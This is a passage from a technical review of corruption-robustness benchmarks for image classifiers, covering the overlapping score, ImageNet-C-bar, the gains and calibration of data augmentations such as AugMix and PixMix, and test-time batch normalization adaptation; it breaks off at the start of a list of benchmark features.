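Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure similarity without a feature space. They train one network on corruption 1, another on corruption 2 and a third on clean images, then test how much training on each corruption helps with the other. For each network they calculate $R$, its accuracy on a corruption divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlapping score is

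$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)} - R_2^{\text{clean}}}{R_2^{(2)} - R_2^{\text{clean}}} + \frac{R_1^{(2)} - R_1^{\text{clean}}}{R_1^{(1)} - R_1^{\text{clean}}}\right)\right\}$$

The lower index is the test corruption, and the upper index is what the network trained on. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the test corruption itself. A score of 1 means the two corruptions are interchangeable, and 0 means neither helps with the other.

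The blur results of Vasiljevic and colleagues illustrate the overlapping score, with top-5 accuracy in place of ordinary accuracy. Training on strong defocus improves accuracy on camera shake 52% as much as training on camera shake does. Training on camera shake improves accuracy on strong defocus 81% as much as training on strong defocus does. The overlapping score is the average of the two, about 0.66.

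Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The noises overlap heavily, and the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlap considerably. Two architectures gave very similar results. A method that learns to handle one of these corruptions is therefore likely to improve on several, and the benchmark counts each improvement separately.

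They then compared published networks on eight strongly overlapping corruptions (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and on the other seven. They also searched for corruptions that don't overlap with ImageNet-C and found two. "Border" covers the edges of an image with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square inside it. The table gives corruption error relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

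| Network | 8 overlapping corruptions | 7 other corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improved more on the overlapping group. On border and obstruction, three of them did worse than standard training, while AugMix did slightly better on one and no better on the other. These results are what the overlap objection predicts, but both new corruptions completely hide part of the picture, which is a different problem from degrading all of it. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) later used the overlapping score to build new benchmarks. Mintun and colleagues used their own feature space to select the corruptions for ImageNet-C-bar.

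A simpler check is to train the same model with and without the suspect augmentations. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) does this for a system that detects abnormal images. One version is trained with zoom and brightness changes that cover the same ranges as the two test changes, and the other leaves out the overlapping operations. The paper bases its conclusions about robustness on the second version, but notes that the remaining blur and noise may still contribute.

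### What the experiments show about confidence

Mintun et al., Yin et al., and Laugros et al. all measured error or accuracy, not calibration, so their results don't show how a network's confidence changes as corruptions become less similar to its training images. Recording the confidence of the 512 networks could help answer this without new training, by showing whether calibration error rises with MSD and whether it still does among networks with equal accuracy.

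Vasiljevic and colleagues measured a form of confidence, the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Entropy is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class and rises as the probability spreads over more classes. For the original VGG-16, average entropy was 1.18 on sharp images and 3.80 on strongly defocused ones, so the network was much less confident on a blur it had not been trained on. After training on several strengths of defocus, its average entropy on the strongly defocused images was only 1.66. The increase in confidence was at least partly justified, because top-5 accuracy on these images rose from 61.0% to 87.0%.

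On horizontal motion blur, the same training lowered top-5 accuracy from 83.3% to 80.7%. If the training raised the network's confidence on blurred images in general, the network would be more confident on motion-blurred images while getting more of them wrong. Vasiljevic and colleagues report entropy only for sharp and defocused images, so it is unclear from their results whether this happened.

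## Results on corruptions chosen to be unlike the benchmark

Mintun and colleagues tested the overlap objection with two new test sets, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar. Each contains ten corruptions that lie far from the standard 15 in the feature space the study used. Every augmentation they tried lost part of its advantage on these corruptions. On ImageNet, AugMix kept 60% of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept 13%. Mintun and colleagues measured only error rates, and the little evidence on calibration comes from later work.

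### Choosing the corruptions

Mintun and colleagues began with 30 new corruptions adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online. These include warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and patterns that hide part of the picture. Each has ten severity levels, and a person can still recognise the image at every level.

The researchers compared whole candidate test sets of equal difficulty, because picking the most distant corruptions would simply have produced a harder test. A corruption that ruins the image probably lies far from everything else. Each candidate has ten different corruptions at five severities, and it qualifies only if a network with default training makes as many mistakes on it as on the standard set, to within 1%. There are about 30 million ways to pick ten corruptions from 30, even before choosing severities, so they drew a random sample of 100,000 qualifying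 candidates.

For each candidate they calculated the average distance from its corruptions to the nearest standard one:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{c \,\in\, \text{new}}\Bigl[\min_{c' \in\, \text{standard}} d_{\mathrm{MMD}}(c, c')\Bigr]$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{MMD}}$ is the distance between the centres of two corruptions. MSD is unsuitable here because it compares augmentations with corruptions. If a candidate has two corruptions whose nearest standard corruptions are 3 and 7 away, its distance is the average, 5. Because only the nearest standard corruption counts, a corruption far from fog but close to impulse noise is treated as close.

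They then ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to the distance on average. They repeated the sampling five times for ImageNet and ten times for CIFAR-10, averaged the rankings and kept the top ten.

| Test set | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Both | blue sample noise, brown noise, checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles |
| ImageNet-C-bar only | plasma noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, caustic refraction |
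| CIFAR-10-C-bar only | circular motion blur, lines, pinch and twirl, ripple, transverse chromatic aberration |

The features came from networks trained with only default augmentation, and Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before they looked at results for any other augmentation. So they did not choose corruptions to make a particular augmentation look bad.

### How much of the gain in accuracy remains

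One way to compare the methods is the retained share, which divides the gain over the baseline on the new corruptions by the gain on the standard ones:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{E^{\text{new}}_{\text{baseline}} - E^{\text{new}}_{\text{method}}}{E^{\text{standard}}_{\text{baseline}} - E^{\text{standard}}_{\text{method}}}$$

The shares below follow from the error rates that Mintun and colleagues report for ResNet-50. For AugMix on ImageNet, the share is (57.7 − 52.4) / (58.1 − 49.2) = 5.3 / 8.9, or 60%. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

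| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on standard set | Gain on new set | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
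| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian have nearly equal errors on ImageNet-C, at 49.2% and 49.3%. On the new corruptions, AugMix's error is 4.2 points lower, a difference that the standard benchmark doesn't show.

On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network, the methods keep more of their gains.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C-bar error | Gain on standard set | Gain on new set | Retained share |
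|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.0 | 27.1 | | | |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 80 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 70 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 33 |

Mintun and colleagues report the change in error between the two sets. (For AugMix on CIFAR-10, their main table gives +5.9, but 16.0 − 11.1 is 4.9, the figure in their appendix.) This measure can mislead, because a larger gain can shrink by more points. On ImageNet, error rises by 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix. That is nearly all of Patch Gaussian's gain, but the combination keeps more than half of its much larger gain and has the lowest error of any method on the new set.

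### Differences between individual corruptions

The results behind these averages differ widely between corruptions. This table gives the reduction in error for each corruption in ImageNet-C-bar, again from the results of Mintun and colleagues. Negative numbers mean that the augmentation increased the error.

| Corruption | Baseline error | AugMix | Patch Gaussian | ANT | DeepAugment with AugMix |
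|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sample noise | 68.6 | 25.4 | 8.3 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 15.3 | 31.0 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −0.4 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 1.9 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 3.7 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
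| Sparkles | 32.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −3.8 | 3.8 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −3.5 | 2.3 |

Blue sample noise accounts for almost half of AugMix's total gain and about three quarters of Patch Gaussian's, but it probably should not count as unfamiliar. Mintun and colleagues note that it is similar in concept to impulse noise, one of the standard corruptions, and that the large distance between the two may be a failure of their measure. Impulse noise adds bright pixels and blue sample noise adds dark ones, which may be enough to separate them in the feature space.

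When Mintun and colleagues exclude blue sample noise and checkerboard, the baseline error is 57.4%, compared with 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. As a share of each method's gain on the full ImageNet-C, the remaining improvement falls to 35% for AugMix and 2% for Patch Gaussian. AutoAugment drops from the highest share in the table to about 3%, because checkerboard was one of its best corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it does well on checkerboard because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the image, much like the squares that a checkerboard covers.

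With ten corruptions, the average depends heavily on which ones are included. AugMix's share ranges from 22% to 77% depending on which two are left out, so the difference between its 60% and the DeepAugment versions' 55% and 58% is too small to support much of a conclusion. AugMix's lead over Patch Gaussian is more secure, since its average error is lower whichever two are left out.

Patch Gaussian's results on CIFAR-10-C-bar are similar. Its error on blue sample noise falls from 42.9% to 9.0%, which accounts for its entire average gain. Its average error on the other nine corruptions is slightly higher than the baseline's, mainly because its error on transverse chromatic aberration, which shifts the colour channels relative to each other, rises from 42.9% to 59.5%. AugMix reduces error on every corruption except brown noise, including a drop from 42.9% to 19.2% on chromatic aberration.

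### A control with other kinds of network

The new corruptions might simply be harder for any network that is better than the baseline. To rule this out, Mintun and colleagues tested five robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation.

| Network | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 with weakly supervised pretraining | 38.1% | 39.2% | +1.1 |
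| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% | −2.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% | +0.1 |
| Small Vision Transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% | −2.8 |

Three of the five do better on the new corruptions, and none gets worse by more than 1.1 points. All five keep more than 90% of their advantage over the baseline ResNet-50. This is good evidence that the losses in the augmentation experiments come from the choice of augmentation, not the difficulty of the new set.

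The two EfficientNets give a small example of the same effect. Noisy Student training, which combines augmentation with a new training procedure, improves EfficientNet-B0 by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. It therefore retains 33% of its gain, although both gains are small and come from one network each.

### What the retained share leaves out

Mintun and colleagues kept the ten corruptions farthest from the benchmark out of 30 candidates, so their result is a harsh estimate of how much of its gain a method keeps on unfamiliar corruptions. If the 30 candidates are a reasonable sample of what can happen to an image, the average unfamiliar corruption is closer to the benchmark than those in ImageNet-C-bar, and a method should keep more of its gain there.

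The selection procedure maximises distance from the standard corruptions but does not account for distance from the training augmentations. A new corruption can therefore be unlike everything in ImageNet-C and still resemble something a particular method trains on, as checkerboard does for AutoAugment. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, MSD still correlates strongly with error for many of the corruptions, so part of the gain that remains on these corruptions also depends on their similarity to the training augmentations. Mintun and colleagues attribute the advantage of AugMix and DeepAugment to their breadth, which makes them more likely to produce images similar to an unanticipated corruption. This still benefits users, provided the augmentations also resemble the corruptions that occur in practice.

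Similarity between augmentations and corruptions may not explain every drop in gain. Stylized-ImageNet looks unlike any of the corruptions, yet it keeps only a third of its ImageNet-C gain on ImageNet-C-bar. It mainly changes texture, so it may help mostly with corruptions of fine detail, and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of those than ImageNet-C. In the table above, AugMix gains most on blue sample noise and the two regular wave patterns, and almost nothing on plasma and brown noise, which vary slowly across the image. Yin and colleagues' explanation based on frequency fits this pattern at least as well as one based on similarity.

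The training recipes also differ. For ANT and both versions of DeepAugment, Mintun and colleagues used a single network released with the original paper, while the other ImageNet results average five training runs. If a released network had a generally better training recipe, it would do better on any test set, which would raise its retained share. The comparison between AugMix and Patch Gaussian doesn't have this problem, because Mintun and colleagues trained the networks for both in the same way.

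### Later methods

Modas and colleagues, who developed PRIME, repeated the comparison on ImageNet with ResNet-50. They report accuracy, and the retained shares follow from their figures.

| Training | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C-bar accuracy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 40.0% | |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 46.5% | 71% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 48.3% | 62% |
| PRIME | 55.0% | 49.6% | 61% |

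The shares for AugMix and DeepAugment are somewhat higher than in the original study, though the baseline here is a different network. With a smaller network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the shares fall to 54% for AugMix, 48% for DeepAugment and 45% for PRIME. On that subset, an ordinary network is 55.1% accurate on the new corruptions and 49.7% accurate on the standard ones, so there is less accuracy to gain on the new ones.

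Modas and colleagues measured how closely PRIME's images match the benchmark's. They made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 photographs and, for every corrupted version, found the closest augmented one in the feature space of a separate network. The average distance to the closest image was 0.0077 for PRIME, 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0254 for unaltered photographs. PRIME never adds noise, but they found that mixing a photograph with recoloured copies of itself produces something like noise. In a smaller experiment, colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%.

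PRIME's training images are about twice as close to the standard corruptions as AugMix's, and PRIME keeps a smaller share of its gain on the new corruptions. But its gain on them is still larger, at 9.6 points against AugMix's 6.5. Resemblance to the benchmark inflates PRIME's standard score but does not fully explain it.

The original study left out mixup because its blended labels make it harder to isolate the effect of the images. The 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues includes mixup and uses mCE for both test sets.

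| Training | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C-bar mCE | Gain on standard set | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.7 | 79.4 | | |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

Mixup and the 600-epoch recipe that includes it both help more on the new corruptions than on the standard ones. A point of mCE may not mean the same on both sets, because the score gives some corruptions more weight than others. But nothing here suggests that mixup's gain depends on resemblance to ImageNet-C.

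A recent method from Yang and colleagues looks for internal filters whose output changes little when an image is corrupted, and replaces less stable filters with flipped and shuffled copies of the stable ones. When added to AugMix, it lowers mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raises it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4. With ordinary training, it lowers mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

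The largest improvement on ImageNet-C-bar comes from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021). The method mixes each training photograph with structurally complex pictures unrelated to the classes, without changing the photograph's label. These pictures are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate a particular unit in a network. The mixing takes up to four rounds, and each round adds or multiplies in either one of these pictures or an altered copy of the photograph.

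PixMix lowers ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%, compared with 55.0% for mixup and 56.5% for AugMix in the same tests. However, most corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar lay a pattern over the image, and so does PixMix. Its error falls most on concentric sine waves (from 86% to 48%), single-frequency noise (80% to 47%) and plasma noise (77% to 48%). These three account for 60% of its total improvement. Its error falls only 4 points on caustic refraction, which bends the image without adding a pattern. The overlap objection may therefore apply to PixMix even on a test set meant to rule it out. Mixup also lays one picture over another, but its gains are more even, between 3 and 9 points on every corruption.

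Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues compare noise-based methods separately because these methods sometimes nearly overlap with the test corruptions. In their results, ANT lowers mCE on ImageNet-C by 11.2 points but leaves the error on ImageNet-C-bar unchanged at 61.0%. Mintun and colleagues had found a gain of 3.8 points for ANT, so even the 41% retained share may be too high.

### Calibration on the new corruptions

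Calibration results for these test sets are scarce, and many studies of calibration under corruption use only the standard sets. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, measure ECE on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C and state that the test corruptions do not overlap with their augmentations. This is the usual exclusion by type, so the augmentations may still resemble the test corruptions in ways that MSD detects. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, claim that their method gives well-calibrated probabilities, and their benchmarks include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions). Hu and colleagues, who found that NoisyMix could have a higher ECE than ordinary training, also used the standard CIFAR sets.

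*PixMix* has the most useful data because Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues measured RMS calibration error on both kinds of test set for several methods. For CIFAR, they trained a wide residual network with each method, but left out AugMix's consistency loss because it needs at least three times the memory. Besides the augmentations, they tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. The table gives the RMS calibration errors in per cent and the retained shares calculated from them.

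| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Retained share | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.7 | 22.4 | | 31.2 | 30.9 | |
| Mixup | 12.1 | 10.9 | 108% | 13.0 | 12.9 | 99% |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.0 | 13.2 | 95% | 13.8 | 13.9 | 98% |
| PixMix | 3.7 | 5.3 | 90% | 8.1 | 8.9 | 95% |
| AutoAugment | 14.8 | 16.6 | 73% | 24.9 | 22.8 | 129% |
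| AugMix | 9.4 | 12.6 | 74% | 18.8 | 22.5 | 68% |

AugMix keeps 74% of its calibration gain on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100. It keeps similar shares of its accuracy gain, 71% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. This fits the earlier evidence that its calibration improves mainly because it makes fewer mistakes.

Mixup and Outlier Exposure keep nearly all of their calibration gains on these corruptions. Outlier Exposure hardly changes accuracy on corrupted images, so its gain must come from lower confidence. Much of mixup's gain also comes from lower confidence. This effect carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, as expected from the decomposition of the calibration error.

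AugMix's confidence seems to respond only weakly to the unfamiliar corruptions. From CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-10-C-bar, its error rate rises by 4.0 points and its calibration error by 3.2. If calibration error roughly follows the gap between confidence and accuracy, average confidence falls by less than one point while accuracy falls by four. On CIFAR-100, the same method suggests that confidence falls by about two points, while accuracy falls by nearly six. PixMix loses about as much accuracy as AugMix on each dataset, but its calibration error rises by only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100.

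Even so, AugMix is no worse calibrated than the ordinary network on unfamiliar corruptions, and on CIFAR-10-C-bar its calibration error is little more than half as large.

On ImageNet, the retained share is a poor guide to calibration. Mintun and colleagues matched the two test sets for classification error, but the ordinary ResNet-50 in *PixMix* has a calibration error of 12.0% on the benchmark and 20.7% on the new set. This leaves far more room for improvement on the new set, so AugMix would "retain" 204% of its gain. The percentage reduction from each set's baseline is a fairer comparison.

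| Training | ImageNet-C calibration error | ImageNet-C-bar calibration error | Reduction on standard set | Reduction on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0% | 20.7% | | |
| Mixup | 7.3% | 13.2% | 39% | 36% |
| AutoAugment | 8.0% | 14.3% | 33% | 31% |
| AugMix | 9.2% | 15.0% | 23% | 28% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 6.5% | 14.0% | 46% | 32% |
| ANT | 10.3% | 19.3% | 14% | 7% |
| PixMix | 6.3% | 5.8% | 48% | 72% |

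By this measure, mixup, AutoAugment and AugMix do about as well on the new corruptions as on the standard ones, while Stylized-ImageNet and ANT do worse on the new ones. Some of the improvement may come from longer training. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 90 epochs, but their baseline may not have had this extra training, since its clean error of 23.9% is that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Cutout lowers the error on ImageNet-C-bar by less than one point but lowers the calibration error there from 20.7% to 17.1%.

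The absolute figures are less reassuring than the reductions. Apart from PixMix, every method in the table has a higher calibration error on ImageNet-C-bar than the ordinary network has on ImageNet-C. AugMix's error rises from 9.2% on ImageNet-C to 15.0% on ImageNet-C-bar. PixMix's error is much lower, at 5.8%, but ImageNet-C-bar is the test set whose patterns most resemble PixMix's own training images.

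*PixMix* reports calibration only as an average over corruptions, as the original AugMix results do. AugMix could therefore still be badly overconfident on inverse sparkles, where it misclassifies about three quarters of the images.

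## Batch normalization adaptation at test time and its dependence on how the benchmark is built

Batch normalization adaptation replaces some of the averages stored in a trained network with averages computed from the corrupted test images. It needs neither labels nor further training. On ImageNet-C, it lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, while AugMix training lowered it to 65.3. The overlap objection does not apply to this technique, because it uses no training augmentation. But ImageNet-C groups its images by corruption, and shuffling them almost eliminates the gain.

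### How the adaptation works

Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels. A channel responds to one pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of green, and produces a number, its activation, for every position in the image. Batch normalization puts these activations on a common scale. It subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each activation $x$ in the channel and divides by a standard deviation:

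$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are computed over all images and positions in the current batch. At test time the network normally uses running averages stored during training, so its prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

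A corruption can make the stored mean and variance wrong. Blur weakens edges, for example, so a channel that responds to edges produces smaller and less varied activations than it did in training. The next layer then receives inputs in a different range from the one its weights were trained on. Adaptation recomputes the mean and variance on the corrupted images without changing any weights.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, ignoring $\epsilon$. On a clean image, a weak match with the channel's pattern gives an activation of 0 and a strong match gives 6. If a corruption halves every activation and adds 4, these values become 4 and 7, and the channel has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 on corrupted images.

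| Images and statistics | Mean | Variance | Weak match, normalized | Strong match, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, stored statistics | 2 | 4 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Corrupted, stored statistics | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Corrupted, blended statistics | 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| Corrupted, test statistics | 5 | 1 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

When the values are normalized with the stored statistics, the weak match now looks fairly good. Using the test statistics instead makes both values exactly what they were on the clean image.

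The third row uses a formula from Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, for cases with too few test images to estimate the statistics reliably:

$$w = \frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

The subscript $s$ marks the stored training statistics, $t$ marks the statistics of the $n$ test images, and $w$ is the weight of the test statistics. $N$ is the number of images the stored statistics count for. With $N = 0$ the network uses only the test statistics, and with a very large $N$ it barely adapts. The table uses $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, so $w$ is one third and the mean is ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3. Schneider and colleagues suggest an $N$ between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 test images.

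Adaptation works perfectly in the example because the corruption changed every activation by the same rule. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, point out that adaptation exactly reverses a change of the form $ax + b$ if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every image and position. To illustrate why real corruptions might come close to this, they describe a channel that responds to green, which often indicates a frog in the training images. If a corruption makes every picture greener, a little green is no longer evidence of a frog, and subtracting the new mean accounts for this.

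### Gains in accuracy

Schneider and colleagues adapted 25 standard ImageNet networks and improved the mCE of every architecture family, typically by about 10 points. They also adapted networks trained with several of the augmentations discussed earlier. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, show each method's advantage over ordinary training before and after full adaptation.

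| Training of ResNet-50 | mCE, unadapted | mCE, batches of 8 | mCE, full adaptation | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 | | |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 23.1 | 16.8 |

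If an augmentation helped only by preparing the network for changed means and variances, adaptation would make it redundant. With adaptation, Stylized-ImageNet loses almost two thirds of its lead, but AugMix keeps nearly all of its own. AugMix training must therefore provide some benefit that updating the statistics cannot. That benefit could still come from familiarity with images similar to the corrupted test images, since training changes the weights as well as the statistics.

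Adapting to a single image with $N = 16$ lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. Without the stored statistics, adaptation needed about eight images to outperform the unadapted network and achieved most of its gain with 16 to 32. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also found a significant improvement from a few corrupted samples.

Batch normalization itself does not seem to make networks vulnerable. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks without it, using either group normalization, which computes statistics within each image, or Fixup, which sets the starting weights so that normalization is unnecessary. These networks had mCEs of 72.4 and 72.0 respectively, better than the batch-normalized network before adaptation but much worse than the same network after adaptation.

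Adaptation did not help networks pretrained on very large collections of images. It improved a 101-layer ResNeXt trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, but the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues conclude that pretraining on this scale can remove the shift in means and variances. This may be because the web images already include corrupted ones.

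### Effects on calibration

Burns and Steinhardt measured both accuracy and ECE. They used a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and a ResNet-50 for the ImageNet test sets. For each combination of corruption and severity, they computed new batch normalization statistics from all of its test images. They used Stylized-ImageNet as a test set, along with ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. All figures are percentages.

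| Test set | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, adapted | ECE, stored | ECE, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 25.0 | 15.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 30.9 | 12.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

On the three corruption benchmarks, accuracy rises by more points than the ECE falls, so the higher accuracy could explain the whole improvement in calibration, as it could for AugMix. On Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy rises by only three points while the ECE falls by 18, so the adapted network must be much less confident there.

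Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, looked at confidence more closely. They tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, using all 19 corruption types, including the four extra ones, and computed the statistics from batches of 500 and 100 images respectively. The ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.28. Adaptation reduced its overconfidence by slightly lowering its confidence and by making it right more often at a given level of confidence, without making it underconfident.

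Nado and colleagues' explanation is that corrupted images push the activations outside the range that occurred in training, where nothing constrained the network's output. Adaptation brings them back into that range, mostly into parts of it where the network gives uncertain predictions. They also compare the division by $\sigma$ to temperature scaling. Unlike the usual fixed temperature, $\sigma$ changes with every batch and needs no labels. This fits their finding that adaptation beat temperature scaling on corrupted images.

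Adaptation also improves the Brier score, so its benefit does not come from vague predictions alone. On CIFAR-10-C, the Brier score of an adapted ensemble of ten networks hardly changed as the corruptions became more severe. On ImageNet-C, adaptation gave ensembles their best accuracy and Brier score but a higher ECE. Nado and colleagues suspect that the higher ECE comes from the choice of 30 bins. Underconfidence may also explain it, since averaging the members' predictions and adapting the statistics can both lower confidence, much as combining ensembles with mixup did in the work of Wen and colleagues.

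Changed statistics might also serve as a warning. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between the stored and new statistics, which can be measured without labels, correlates with a network's error. Within a single type of corruption, a straight line fitted to the distance predicted accuracy to within about 1 to 2 percentage points. A line fitted on a spare corruption was off by about 5 to 15 points when applied to others in the same family. The distance is therefore too imprecise to replace a confidence estimate, but a large one would at least indicate that the images are unlike those in training.

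### Clean images and natural shifts

Clean images should not need adaptation, which can slightly lower accuracy on them. In tests by Burns and Steinhardt, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, from 63.8% to 60.3% on TinyImageNet and from 76.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet. They traced the loss on the smaller datasets to an augmentation that pads training images with black and crops them at random, which leaves many with a black edge that the test images lack. This difference does not hurt an unadapted network, but it changes the means, so adaptation wrongly corrects for it.

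Burns and Steinhardt then applied the training augmentations to the test images while computing the statistics, but not while making predictions. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 returned to 94.8%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 83.6% to 86.7%. On ImageNet-C, however, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 43.3%. The ECE rose slightly on all five shifted test sets.

Results on newly collected photographs are also weaker. On ImageNetV2, Nado and colleagues found that adaptation lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The ECE improved from 0.085 to 0.065, but not enough to make up for the lost accuracy, and the Brier score worsened from about 0.51 to 0.55 (after undoing the paper's division by the 1,000 classes). For an ensemble, even the ECE worsened, from 0.020 to 0.026. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation worsened accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C for a Noisy Student network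 pretrained on 300 million images, which agrees with Schneider and colleagues' finding for the Instagram models.

Burns and Steinhardt think adaptation works like style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another and can do so by matching the same statistics. In their view, adaptation gives corrupted images back the texture and contrast of the training photographs. It should therefore help when a shift changes texture, as in ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, but not when it changes the content of the photographs.

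### Benchmark features that help adaptation

Four features of ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C suit the method:

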